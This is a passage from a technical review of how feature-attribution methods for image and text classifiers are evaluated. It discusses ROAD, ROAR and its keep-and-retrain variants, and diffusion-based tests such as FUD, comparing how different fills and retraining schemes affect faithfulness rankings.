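Guided Backpropagation comes out slightly ahead with the mean colour, while the Integrated Gradients variant leads with noisy linear imputation. When Rong and colleagues removed the least relevant half instead, the Integrated Gradients variant was far ahead with either fill, at about 81% against 70%. So with noisy linear imputation, both removal orders favour the Integrated Gradients variant.

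Rong and colleagues measured this kind of consistency across all eight methods with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Filling with the mean colour gave a correlation between the two removal orders of −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. Noisy linear imputation raised it to 0.61 and 0.58.

They suggest that leakage caused much of the earlier inconsistency. That fits the result with retraining, but it doesn't explain the rise from 0.01 to 0.58 without retraining, where no classifier could learn from the masks. That rise is more likely due to a smaller distribution shift. When the half of the pixels ranked least relevant by the Integrated Gradients variant was removed, the original classifier kept an accuracy of 81.0% with noisy linear imputation, but only 57.6% with the mean colour.

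Noisy linear imputation also made the retrained and unretrained tests agree more closely. The correlation between their rankings rose from 0.15 to 0.84 with most-relevant-first removal, and from 0.09 to 0.94 with least-relevant-first removal. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary. Without it, testing one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

Those two high correlations compare ROAD with a retrained test that uses the same fill. The correlation between ROAD's rankings and those of the original ROAR, which fills with the mean colour, was 0.66 for most relevant first and 0.85 for least relevant first. These are the relevant figures for judging ROAD as a less computationally demanding substitute for published ROAR scores.

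### GAN filling and larger photographs

ROAD looks less dependable in the appendices to Rong and colleagues' paper than in the main results. One appendix tests a fill from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained against a second network that is itself trained to distinguish the first one's outputs from real data. Another repeats the experiments on Food-101, a dataset of high-resolution photographs of 101 dishes, for which the team trained more than a thousand models. The table gives the rank correlation between the two removal orders in each case.

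| Dataset and test | Mean colour | Noisy linear | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, not retrained | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

The GAN hid the mask better than either of the other fills, but on CIFAR-10 it gave lower correlations between the removal orders than noisy linear imputation did, so hiding the mask is not enough to make the orders agree. Rong and colleagues found that the GAN added features of its own, such as new patterns on a dog's body, and produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. Unlike noisy linear imputation, it also needed training and tuning.

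ROAD corresponds to the noisy linear column without retraining. Its correlation was 0.58 on CIFAR-10 but −0.03 on Food-101, where filling with the mean colour did better. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and explain that the curves on Food-101 often lie so close together that small differences change the ranking. That may well be right, but it also means that a tester with photographs of ordinary size can't count on the consistency seen on CIFAR-10.

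Agreement between retrained and unretrained tests was much higher, at 0.81 for both removal orders. The results therefore support skipping retraining more strongly than they support expecting both removal orders to rank the same method first.

The CIFAR-10 correlations have error margins of about 0.01, but these cover only the variation between repeated runs with the same eight attribution methods. All eight are versions of two basic methods, and a more varied selection could give quite different correlations.

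### ROAD in later work

Later researchers have often adopted ROAD because of the original results. *Smaller is Better* (2025), on AI systems in vehicles, prefers it to insertion and deletion because it "avoids distribution shifts", which is too strong a claim. *H-Sets* (2026) uses only the most-relevant-first order, on the grounds that the original paper found the same results for both orders. This overstates the agreement. The results for the two orders had a correlation of 0.58, and on Food-101 they did not agree at all.

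*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from applying ROAD to nine attribution methods on the HLS Burn Scar dataset of satellite images. The methods ranked in the same order whether the test removed the most relevant or the least relevant features first. Some of this agreement must be luck, because five of the nine had least-relevant-first areas between 0.620 and 0.629, with a reported variability of about 0.01 each, so their order could easily have been different. The best and worst methods differed much more clearly, with areas of 0.114 and 0.234 when the most relevant features were removed first (lower is better), and 0.657 and 0.527 when the least relevant were removed first (higher is better). The paper presents ROAD as a complement to ordinary deletion and insertion tests and says it reduces some artefacts without eliminating every distribution shift.

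The share of pixels removed can greatly affect the size of a result. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, the gap in ROAD scores between the paper's own method and Integrated Gradients was 23.26 points at the 10% setting and 4.94 points at the 20% setting. A score at a single setting may therefore make a small advantage look large.

*Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity* (2024) reports a problem with using ROAD to evaluate attribution maps for a model that locates schools in satellite images. ROAD replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. When an attribution method failed to produce a meaningful map, the procedure sometimes replaced the entire image. Confidence then fell sharply, so the useless map appeared to be excellent. This probably happened because pixels were selected by a threshold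 on the saliency score, and every pixel of a blank map has the same score. The researchers used an edge detector to find such maps and set their confidence drops to zero. A simpler safeguard is to replace a fixed number of pixels, break ties at random and check how many pixels changed.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates parts of a video instead of retraining the model, and compares the result with random deletions of the same size. It uses these random deletions in place of ROAD's leakage check. They measure how much of a drop comes from deleting anything at all. But random masks carry no information about the class, so they can't measure how much a real mask reveals about the class.

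### Scattered pixels and large holes

Gradient-based maps often have high-scoring pixels scattered among low-scoring ones. If the tester removes the high-scoring pixels, each removed pixel still has neighbours on several sides that largely determine its original value. Noisy linear imputation then nearly restores the picture, so the test removes very little information.

This makes high accuracy hard to interpret when the least relevant pixels are removed first. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the original classifier's accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 81.0% when Rong and colleagues removed the least relevant half of the pixels. The classifier may not need those pixels, as the map indicates, or it may use them and the fill supplied good copies. Removing pixels in random order with the same fill helps to separate these explanations, because the fill will usually restore randomly scattered pixels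 well too.

The arrangement of the pixels that a map marks as relevant can also bias a comparison between maps. Suppose one map marks a compact region and another marks the same number of pixels scattered over the picture. Removing the most relevant pixels first destroys more information with the compact map, because the middle of its hole is far from any surviving pixel. That would give the compact map an advantage even if both maps were equally faithful. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, the scattered map could have the advantage, because the pixels it keeps are spread out and support a good reconstruction of the rest. This may be one reason the two orders sometimes rank maps differently.

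Removing larger pieces avoids some of these problems. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, remove superpixels (groups of adjoining pixels) because single pixels share so much information with their neighbours. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) removes patches 16 pixels wide because its generative fill works poorly on isolated pixels.

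Noisy linear imputation has the opposite weakness with large holes, because it can carry colour and shading across a hole but not texture. If the tester removes the whole dog from the photograph, the method leaves a smooth, greenish blob in a detailed lawn. Few training photographs contain anything like it, so distribution shift returns. Rong and colleagues also observed that their filled pictures became blurrier as they removed more pixels.

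Picard and colleagues found a trade-off between removing information and staying in-distribution. They also argue that any fill computed from the picture will carry some of the picture's content back into the removed region. The eleven existing fills they tested didn't include noisy linear imputation, so they didn't measure where it falls on this trade-off. Their argument still applies to it directly.

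Blücher and colleagues included a neighbour fill, Telea's algorithm, among the five fills they compared. They replaced randomly chosen superpixels and recorded the probability the classifier still assigned to its original class. The choice of fill affected this score more than anything else they varied. The typical spread was 0.188 across fills, compared with 0.074 across different numbers of superpixels, 0.055 across models and 0.037 across superpixel shapes.

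They treat a high score as a sign that the altered pictures are reliable inputs. But a fill that restored the missing content would also score highly, so the score can't show whether the fill has removed anything. Poolpol and colleagues point to ROAD as an in-distribution alternative to fixed values, although they did not include it among the four replacements they compared on breast scans.

Whether the fill removes the watermark from the dog photograph depends on where the tester draws the mask. If the mask covers the whole corner with some margin, the fill contains only background colours and the watermark is gone. If it follows the letters closely, the fill leaves smooth, letter-shaped patches in a textured background, which may still be legible. Faint pixels at the edges of the letters can also fall just outside the mask and be included in the averages. If the tester removes only the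 highest-ranked pixels within each letter, the fill draws on the letter's remaining pixels and partly restores it.

A cue that covers a wide area is harder to remove. If the classifier depends on the green of the lawn, for example, replacing one piece of the lawn with an average of its surroundings leaves that piece green, and the probability of "dog" may hardly change. The same is true of conditional fills in general, because they choose values that are likely given the rest of the picture.

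### What agreement between tests can show

The main argument for ROAD is that its results are consistent across removal orders and with or without retraining. Consistency is useful evidence, since two tests that give unrelated rankings can't both be measuring the same thing well. But tests can also agree because they share a flaw. For example, if a fill restores most of what the tester removed, the retrained and original classifiers both receive pictures close to the unaltered ones, so their results will be similar.

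Both removal orders can agree and still leave the main question unanswered. Suppose a very simple model outputs the sum of all pixel values. Pixel A has a value of 100 and is in an area where every pixel is 100. Pixel B has a value of 50 and is in an area of 10s, far from A.

| Fill | Drop after removing A | Drop after removing B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 50 |
| Average of the neighbours | 0 | 40 |

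With zero-filling, both removal orders favour a map that ranks A above B, but neighbour filling reverses both results. The agreement between removal orders under zero-filling holds more generally. Picard and colleagues prove that, for any linear model with this fill, the attribution methods that are best at deletion are also best at insertion.

Both fills are valid here. Zero-filling measures a pixel's contribution relative to black, while neighbour filling measures it relative to the pixel's surroundings. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines eight ways of measuring faithfulness and argues that the concept is incompletely specified. On this view, two sound tests can disagree because each completes the definition of faithfulness differently.

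Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement between the removal orders may not be desirable. An attribution method could be very good at identifying irrelevant pixels but only moderately good at ranking the relevant ones, and the two orders should show that difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. Running ROAD in both orders only partly follows that recommendation, because both runs use the same fill. A second test with a different fill is a better check on whether the fill produced the result.

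## Filling a removed region with a generative model

Neighbour filling leaves a smooth greenish blob where the dog used to be. An inpainter, a model trained to complete photographs with holes in them, can paint grass there instead. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, were the first to build an attribution method on inpainters. They define the prediction without a region as an average over everything that could plausibly have been in it:

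p(c | rest) = average of p(c | rest, fill), with each fill drawn from p(fill | rest),

where c is the class and "rest" is the part of the picture outside the region. Nobody knows the true distribution p(fill | rest) for photographs, so the inpainter serves as an approximation.

Chang and colleagues expect the method to improve as generative models do. Better models would fix blurry or clumsy fills, but even with a perfect model the test would understate the classifier's dependence on the watermark. Suppose that 80% of the training pictures showing a dog on a lawn carry the watermark, and that the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 with it and 0.55 without it. If the tester removes the corner containing the watermark, a perfect inpainter puts the watermark back 80% of the time. The average probability is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.87, a drop of only 0.08, although the watermark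 raises the probability by 0.40. The same problem arises with any cue that usually accompanies the scene, such as the snow around a husky.

### Inpainting in attribution methods

Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, searches for a small region that changes the class score most when an inpainter replaces it, or for a small region that keeps the score high when the inpainter replaces everything else. They compared its maps with others in a removal test on 1,533 ImageNet photographs, filling the holes with the same GAN used to make FIDO's best maps. Those maps lowered the score with the fewest pixels removed. The researchers acknowledge that using the same GAN for both steps may have helped, but report that FIDO maps made with a different generative model, or with a plain average of the surrounding pixels, also beat maps made with the mean colour, blur or noise.

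In an appendix, they tested the quality of the fills by removing random pixels from 1,000 pictures and recording the probability of the correct class. They took a high probability as a sign of a good fill, because random removal shouldn't destroy the information about the object. This measure has the same weakness as Blücher and colleagues' score, because a fill that repaints the object also scores well.

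Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added an inpainter to three existing attribution methods, including LIME. They first tested how well it removes objects by blurring or replacing the bird in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and running the results through a classifier that had identified 92.3% of the originals correctly. Its accuracy fell to 26.4% when the bird was blurred, and to 13.3% when it was replaced with grey, 8.9% with an inpainted background and 4.4% with random noise.

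Agarwal and Nguyen summarise these results by saying that blurred and greyed birds are three times more recognisable than inpainted ones. That is right for blur, but for grey the ratio is only 1.5. Noise made the birds least recognisable, but it also looks least like a photograph, so some of the low accuracy may come from distribution shift. Guessing among a thousand classes would give 0.1% accuracy. Much of the difference between that and the 8.9% for inpainted images may come from the bird's surroundings, so the 8.9% doesn't necessarily mean the inpainter failed.

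When only part of an object was missing, the inpainter could restore it. A grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. When the inpainter filled the same patch, it completed the car, and the probability was 0.840. This is an improvement for someone who wants a tidy heatmap of the whole car, since a grey patch can lower the score wherever it is placed. When a large sliding patch was entirely outside the object's bounding box, the probability changed by 0.09 on average with grey and 0.04 with inpainting. But a tester can't learn from the inpainted image whether the classifier uses the covered part of the car, because the inpainter has restored that part.

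The resulting maps did better in an ordinary deletion test. The area under the deletion curve fell from 0.200 to 0.177 for the sliding-patch method and from 0.136 to 0.117 for LIME. Random maps scored 0.208. This is stronger evidence than Chang and colleagues' comparison, because the test filled removed regions with zeros, which is closer to the original methods' grey patches than to inpainting.

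The inpainter's results also depend on whether the object or the background is removed. When Agarwal and Nguyen gave the same inpainter photographs in which only the bird remained, it put feathers and beaks in the background. It had not learned to generate a background from an object alone. Late in a least-relevant-first test, it has to do roughly that, because little but the object remains if the map is good.

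Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, describe the general problem as one of false negatives. If the fill is highly correlated with the original content, replacing an important pixel barely changes the model's output, so the map doesn't mark that pixel as important. Their remedy is to use knockoffs, an idea from statistics. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a variable that can be swapped with the original without changing the joint distribution of the data, but is otherwise as weakly correlated with the original as possible. They generated knockoffs of handwritten digits with a small generative model. A version that compressed each digit to 16 numbers overfitted, while one that used 5 gave the best balance between realism and difference from the original. However, many of the knockoffs looked like a typical example of the same digit, so replacing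 parts of a 3 with parts of its knockoff wouldn't remove the evidence for "3".

### How FUD builds a test picture

Zhu and colleagues designed their test, FUD (Faithfulness Under the Distribution), to keep the fill realistic without letting it add evidence for the class. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in many small steps. The pixels go in least-relevant-first order. At each removal level, FUD works like this:

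1. Keep the highest-ranked pixels and replace all the others with random noise.
2. Nudge the picture towards a realistic photograph. The diffusion model supplies the direction, known as the score, which is the gradient of log P(x), where P(x) is the probability density of picture x among real ones.
3. Copy the kept pixels back from the original, so that only the fill changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone. Once the picture is close to the real data, add a second nudge away from the class under test.
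5. Run the finished picture through the classifier and record the probability of that class.

As in other least-relevant-first tests, a higher score is better.

The second nudge is what separates FUD from ordinary inpainting. Writing y for the class, the combined direction for the fill is

∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x).

The first term alone would fill the hole with whatever usually belongs there, including the evidence for y. The second term is meant to counter this. It can only be applied once the image is less noisy, because an ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images, so its gradient on them is unreliable and could push the image further from the data.

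The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so in the ideal case FUD draws fills in proportion to P(x) / P(y | x). This correction is small in the watermark example. A fill with the watermark gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.95 = 0.84, and a fill without it gets 0.2 / 0.55 = 0.36. The watermark therefore returns in 70% of fills instead of 80%, and the average probability of "dog" is 0.83 instead of 0.87.

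A tester can strengthen the class term by multiplying it by a constant, which raises P(y | x) to that power. Zhu and colleagues list a guidance strength of 4 in their settings. In this example, that strength would cut the watermark's share to 31% and the average to 0.67. But the formula doesn't specify the strength at which the fill stops being evidence for "dog" and becomes evidence against it. With a large enough constant, the model would tend to produce the fills that give "dog" the lowest probability under the classifier.

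### More realistic pictures and smoother curves

Zhu and colleagues tested FUD on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation photographs, using eleven attribution methods and two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, in steps of 10 percentage points. The table gives the AUROC of their out-of-distribution detector for each test, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

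| Test | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Gevaert and colleagues' protocol | 0.769 | 0.668 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD has the best figure in both columns, but most of the improvement doesn't require a diffusion model. ROAD, which only solves a set of linear equations, comes within 0.03 of FUD on the ResNet-50.

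The class probability also fell more steadily. Kendall's τ, the measure of steadiness, rose from 0.22 to 0.69 for Integrated Gradients on the ResNet-50, and eight of the eleven methods exceeded 0.8.

Filling a region this way is slow. Each combination of a picture and a map took about 4 seconds with 100 denoising steps, or 0.4 seconds with 10. At 100 steps, a full comparison of eleven methods on 1,000 pictures takes about twelve hours for one classifier.

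None of this establishes that FUD ranks maps correctly. A curve's smoothness depends on the test as much as on the map. FUD ranks a method called FIG last of the eleven and Integrated Gradients third, yet FIG's curves are smoother on both classifiers. The detector's results are also ambiguous. It is an energy detector, which computes how unusual a picture is from the classifier's own class scores, so a fill that brings the object back will tend to make the picture score as ordinary.

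### Restored content

Zhu and colleagues also report that FUD's pictures have much higher quality than those from other tests. They measure quality partly by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses the typical pixel error between two pictures in decibels. FUD averages 25.2 decibels, compared with 10.5 for ordinary insertion and deletion. These values correspond to errors of roughly 5% and 30% of the full brightness range.

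The ratio here evidently compares the altered picture with the original photograph, so a high value means the two are close. In one experiment, the researchers removed half of the pixels according to Integrated Gradients and let FUD fill them in. The ratio was 34.0, an error of about 2%. An appendix shows that, with a tenth of the pixels removed, the distance to the original falls from around 80 to below 5 as FUD works.

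The researchers take this closeness as a sign of quality. It does little harm if the map is right, since the restored pixels didn't matter. But the test is meant to catch wrong maps. Like noisy linear imputation, FUD can nearly restore scattered pixels from their neighbours, so a map may score well even if it marks pixels that the classifier relied on as unimportant. Integrated Gradients tends to produce speckled maps, which may have helped it rank third.

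FUD's rankings differ greatly from those of the tests it is meant to replace. The rank correlation between its published scores and those for ordinary insertion is −0.02, even though both tests give a map a higher score for keeping the right pixels. The ISA method ranks first on insertion and tenth on FUD. Zhu and colleagues conclude that FUD clarifies which methods deserve trust, but the disagreement shows only that at least one of the two tests is badly wrong about these maps, or that they measure different things.

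Settling this would require a case where the right answer is known. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, by Zhou, Booth and colleagues, proposes creating one by modifying the dataset so that the experimenter knows which features a model must use. The FUD paper has no such test in its main text or appendices. It also doesn't include a random ranking, which would have been a much easier check.

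### Side effects of the class term

A random ranking would be especially informative because the class term might produce a smooth decline by itself. The term can lower the probability of "dog" much more when 90% of the pixels are free to change than when 10% are, so the curve could fall steadily for any map, including a useless one.

One of Zhu and colleagues' own experiments is consistent with this. At each removal level, they generated 500 pictures and measured how closely the classifier's confidence tracked the share of pixels kept. The relationship stayed flat while only the realism term was active, then strengthened sharply as soon as the class term became active. They present this as support for their schedule, but it may also mean that much of the signal in a FUD curve comes from the class term.

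How much damage the term can do depends on when it starts, and the paper gives three conflicting accounts of this. According to the main text, the term starts after about 5% of the remaining steps, before features of the original class have formed. In the appendix experiment, it ran only during the last 5%. The pseudocode, read literally, applies it from the beginning and switches it off near the end, the opposite of the stated reasoning.

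If the last 5% is correct, the picture is almost finished when the term is applied. The term can then make only small changes to fine detail along the classifier's gradient, too late to replace a dog's head with grass. Researchers make adversarial examples in much the same way, by changing a picture so slightly that people hardly notice but the classifier's answer changes completely. A drop in probability caused by such changes is not evidence about the removed content.

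The paper is also unclear about which classifier supplies the gradient. The derivation uses the model under test, but the list of settings names a separate pretrained classifier. If the model under test supplies it, the gradient tunes the fill against the same output that the test records. A separate classifier avoids that, but it may not rely on the watermark, and then its gradient won't steer the fill away from the watermark. Anyone running FUD should check the code on both points before interpreting a score.

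Zhu and colleagues recognise part of the risk. They don't offer a version that removes the most relevant pixels first, partly because the class term would then amplify adversarial effects. But a tester who suspects the watermark wants to remove that corner, keep the rest and see whether "dog" becomes less likely. With the class term on, the probability might fall even if the watermark never mattered, but turning the term off may let the generative model put the watermark back.

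### POMELO

Inpainting changes only the removed region, whereas *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) lets the generative model change the whole picture. POMELO is a variant of LIME that replaces the randomly masked copies with several hundred realistic variations of the original, such as the same portrait with different hair and a slightly different face. Because segments are no longer simply present or absent, POMELO scores each one between 0 and 1 for how closely it matches the original. LIME's linear model then predicts the class probability from these scores.

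The researchers compared two kinds of generator with an inpainter and with LIME's usual fills, using a classifier that sorts celebrity portraits by hair colour. The first generator, a normalizing flow, converts a picture into a list of numbers and back without loss, so they could mix a portrait's numbers with random ones and convert the result back into a face. The second, a diffusion model, reversibly adds noise to the portrait, then removes it with a little randomness.

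They measured how unusual the altered portraits were by computing each one's distance from the training data in a network's internal features. The average distance for untouched portraits was 413.

| Source of the altered portraits | Distance |
|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 398 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| Inpainter | 418 |
| Each segment's own mean colour | 423 |
| Blur | 496 |
| Grey | 611 |
| Black | 717 |

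For comparison, CIFAR-10 pictures, which show animals and vehicles rather than portraits, averaged 640, so blacking out parts of a face moved it further out of distribution for the network than those pictures were. Black segments also pushed the predictions towards "black hair". Filling each segment with its own mean colour did nearly as well as the generative models, although this fill preserves much of the evidence for hair colour.

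POMELO's maps overlapped more with hair outlines drawn by people, but that overlap measures plausibility. To test faithfulness, Ademi and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests with five fills: black, grey, segment mean, blur and inpainting. Maps generally did best when the test used the same fill that had produced them, so the researchers were reluctant to draw firm conclusions from their fidelity scores. Their caution is justified, because a map made with black patches describes how the classifier responds to black patches, which is also what a test with black patches measures. The same circularity applies when both the map and the test use inpainting, however realistic the pictures are.

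Changing the whole picture also makes it harder to separate features that occur together. Ademi and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. The generator would always change hair and eyes together, so POMELO would highlight both, even for a classifier that uses only the hair. Its linear model can't separate them because, when the hair and eye numbers rise and fall together, a weight of 1 on the hair and 0 on the eyes fits the data no better than 0.5 on each, or 0 on the hair and 1 on the eyes. The researchers consider highlighting both useful for debugging because it draws attention to correlations in the data, and they describe POMELO as explaining the model and the data distribution together. That description is fair, but finding out whether this classifier uses the eyes requires changing the eyes alone, even if the training data contains no such face.

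POMELO is reasonably fast, at least with the flow, which took about 5 seconds to generate 1,000 variations. LIME's usual fills took 2 seconds, and the diffusion model took 35.

### Rewriting words in text

Deleting words from a sentence causes the same problem as blacking out pixels, because the remaining text may be unlike anything in a language model's training data. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use a second language model, the editor, to replace the words marked by a saliency map with fluent alternatives.

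They trained the editor on labelled sentences with 5% to 50% of the tokens (words or parts of words) hidden, giving it the label and asking for the original sentence. In the test, they hide the 10% of tokens that the map ranks highest and give the editor a different label, such as "negative" for a positive film review. The editor then fills the gaps. If the model under test doesn't change its answer, they hide another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. The score is the average percentage hidden, and lower is better.

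Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two kinds of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each task and one tuned only to follow general instructions. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. On film reviews, 20% to 81% of texts with deleted words were out-of-distribution for the instruction-tuned version, depending on the attribution method, as were at least 97% of those with an "unknown word" marker. With the editors, the share was between 1% and 11%. For the fine-tuned version, no replacement method exceeded 2.3%, so by this measure the editors had little to improve.

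These are the scores on 200 film-review sentences with the smallest editor:

| Attribution method | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Erasure | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Random | 44.6% | 44.8% |

The random row makes these results much easier to judge than FUD's. On the fine-tuned model, gradient size is clearly informative, while Integrated Gradients does no better than chance, perhaps partly because the researchers approximated its integral with only five steps. On the instruction-tuned model the gaps are small, and for news articles no method consistently beats random selection. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty) includes this kind of control in its test for language models, comparing each explanation with matched random ones under several types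 of replacement.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also found that rankings on the instruction-tuned model agreed across their three editors but not across simpler replacements such as deletion. But all three editors had the same kind of training, so we would expect some agreement even if the rankings were wrong.

This test also measures something slightly different from removal, because the editor is meant to add evidence for another class, while FUD is designed to keep new class evidence out of the fill. For example, if the map marks "sense" in "a clear sense of purpose", the editor can change the phrase to "a clear lack of purpose" and reverse the model's answer, but adding "lack" may contribute more to the reversal than removing "sense". A good score shows that the map marks places where a few new words can change the answer. These will often, but not necessarily, be the places the model relied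 on.

The words the editor inserts may themselves be spurious cues, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge. If most reviews mentioning a certain director are negative, the editor can learn to insert the director's name when it has to produce a negative review. The model's answer then flips, the text reads naturally, and the map scores well because it marked a place where a name would fit.

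## Adapting the model to missing regions

Neighbour filling and generative filling make the masked picture resemble the training data. The alternative is to keep a crude fill, such as grey, and adapt the model so that masked pictures are in-distribution for it.

### Remove and retrain

The best-known test of this kind is ROAR, by Hooker and colleagues. In full, it works like this:

1. Train a classifier and make a saliency map for every picture in the training and test sets.
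2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top half, with the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Lower accuracy means a better map.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, Food-101 and a collection of bird photographs. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking at every removal level on every dataset, and no better than an edge detector. Only two kinds of method, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat random. Both combine the attribution maps of 15 noisy copies of a picture. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

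ROAR measures what a new model can learn from the remaining pixels, which may have little to do with what the original model used. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) suggests that this difference explains ROAR's very poor results for some of the most popular attribution methods.

The problem is clearest when features are duplicates. Suppose two classes are equally common, each of two features matches the class exactly, and the original model uses only the first feature.

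| Removed | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy of a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| First feature (used) | 50% | 100% |
| Second feature (unused) | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

A faithful map marks the first feature. Removing that feature reduces the original model to guessing, but a retrained model loses no accuracy because it learns to use the second feature instead. ROAR therefore gives the faithful map the same score as a map that marks the second feature, which the original model does not use.

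Hooker and colleagues recognised that redundancy could delay the fall in accuracy, and recommended testing several removal levels to look for a sudden drop. In the table, accuracy drops suddenly when both features are removed. This shows that the two together carry the information, but not which one the model used.

The watermark in the dog photograph raises the same problem. A classifier retrained on pictures without the watermark would learn to recognise dogs by their appearance. Its accuracy might not fall, even if the original classifier depends heavily on the watermark.

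Hooker and colleagues' toy experiment also illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative about the label, and removed the 12 uninformative ones first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to be removed. The researchers concluded that testing without retraining had wrongly made a terrible ranking look good. But all 16 features in their formula share a large noise term, and a least-squares model like theirs gives weight to the uninformative features because they help to cancel that noise. The early drop therefore at least partly reflected the original model's dependence on those features.

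### Scores that ignore the model

ROAR can also give a good score to a map that doesn't depend on the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) describes data in which the label equals the first of two features and the second is noise. Some models depend on the first feature and others on the second. A map that always marks the first feature gets a better average ROAR score than a map that marks whichever feature each model uses.

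They found a similar effect in photographs of 200 bird species. Removing a random 90% of the pixels left a retrained classifier with 62% accuracy, but removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 5%. Neither mask used any information about a model, and the rectangle lowered accuracy more because it destroyed more of the bird.

Song and colleagues then blurred the saliency maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. This is weaker evidence than the random rectangle result, because blurring may also remove noise from a map and so improve its ranking of pixels. Together, the two results suggest that the shape of the mask accounts for a good part of the score. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, the two best methods tended to remove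 whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels.

### Negative scores

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives another reason for ROAR's odd results. Many attribution methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so strongly negative pixels remain until the end, although they often carry a lot of information.

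A handwritten 7, for example, contains a stroke that could be a 1. A map for "7" may give that stroke negative scores, so ROAR leaves it in place. In pictures of a 1, the same stroke is the main evidence for the class, so ROAR removes it. A retrained classifier can then learn to predict "7" from the stroke. Under simplifying assumptions, Cai and colleagues prove that features shared between classes become more informative after the removal.

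A pixel can get a negative score even if it supports its own class. For example, if a pixel raises the raw score for "7" by 1 but raises the raw score for the main rival, "1", by 2, the probability of "7" falls. Negative scores on the object therefore do not necessarily mean that the map is bad.

Squaring the scores removes their signs, which may help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared did so well. It can't be the whole explanation, because Hooker and colleagues found that squaring alone made the basic methods only slightly better than random.

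Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest, so that a good map gives high accuracy. They call the retrained version KEAR (keep and retrain). A cheaper version, KAFT-C, leaves the original network's inner layers unchanged and adjusts only the final layer. It uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, which makes it about 100 times faster. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), the extended version of the paper, gives these accuracies for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after the removal of 90% of the pixels:

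| Test | Better if | Random | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | lower | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| KEAR | higher | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| KAFT-C | higher | 32.9% | 59.2% | 74.2% | 96.5% |

Integrated Gradients comes last in ROAR and first in the other two tests. But the table also gives reason for caution about KEAR. The top tenth of the pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients gave 99.0% accuracy, and the ROAR row shows that the bottom tenth gave 97.0%. Reversing the Integrated Gradients ranking would therefore still beat plain gradients in KEAR. On CIFAR-10, a reversed SmoothGrad ranking would score 84.2%, slightly above the best real method at 83.9%. This is partly the sign problem again, because strongly negative pixels do matter to the model. But a new classifier can also learn well from very different parts of a picture,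 and KEAR does not prevent that.

KAFT-C is more convincing because it keeps most of the original network. Even so, the new final layer may use information that the old one did not.

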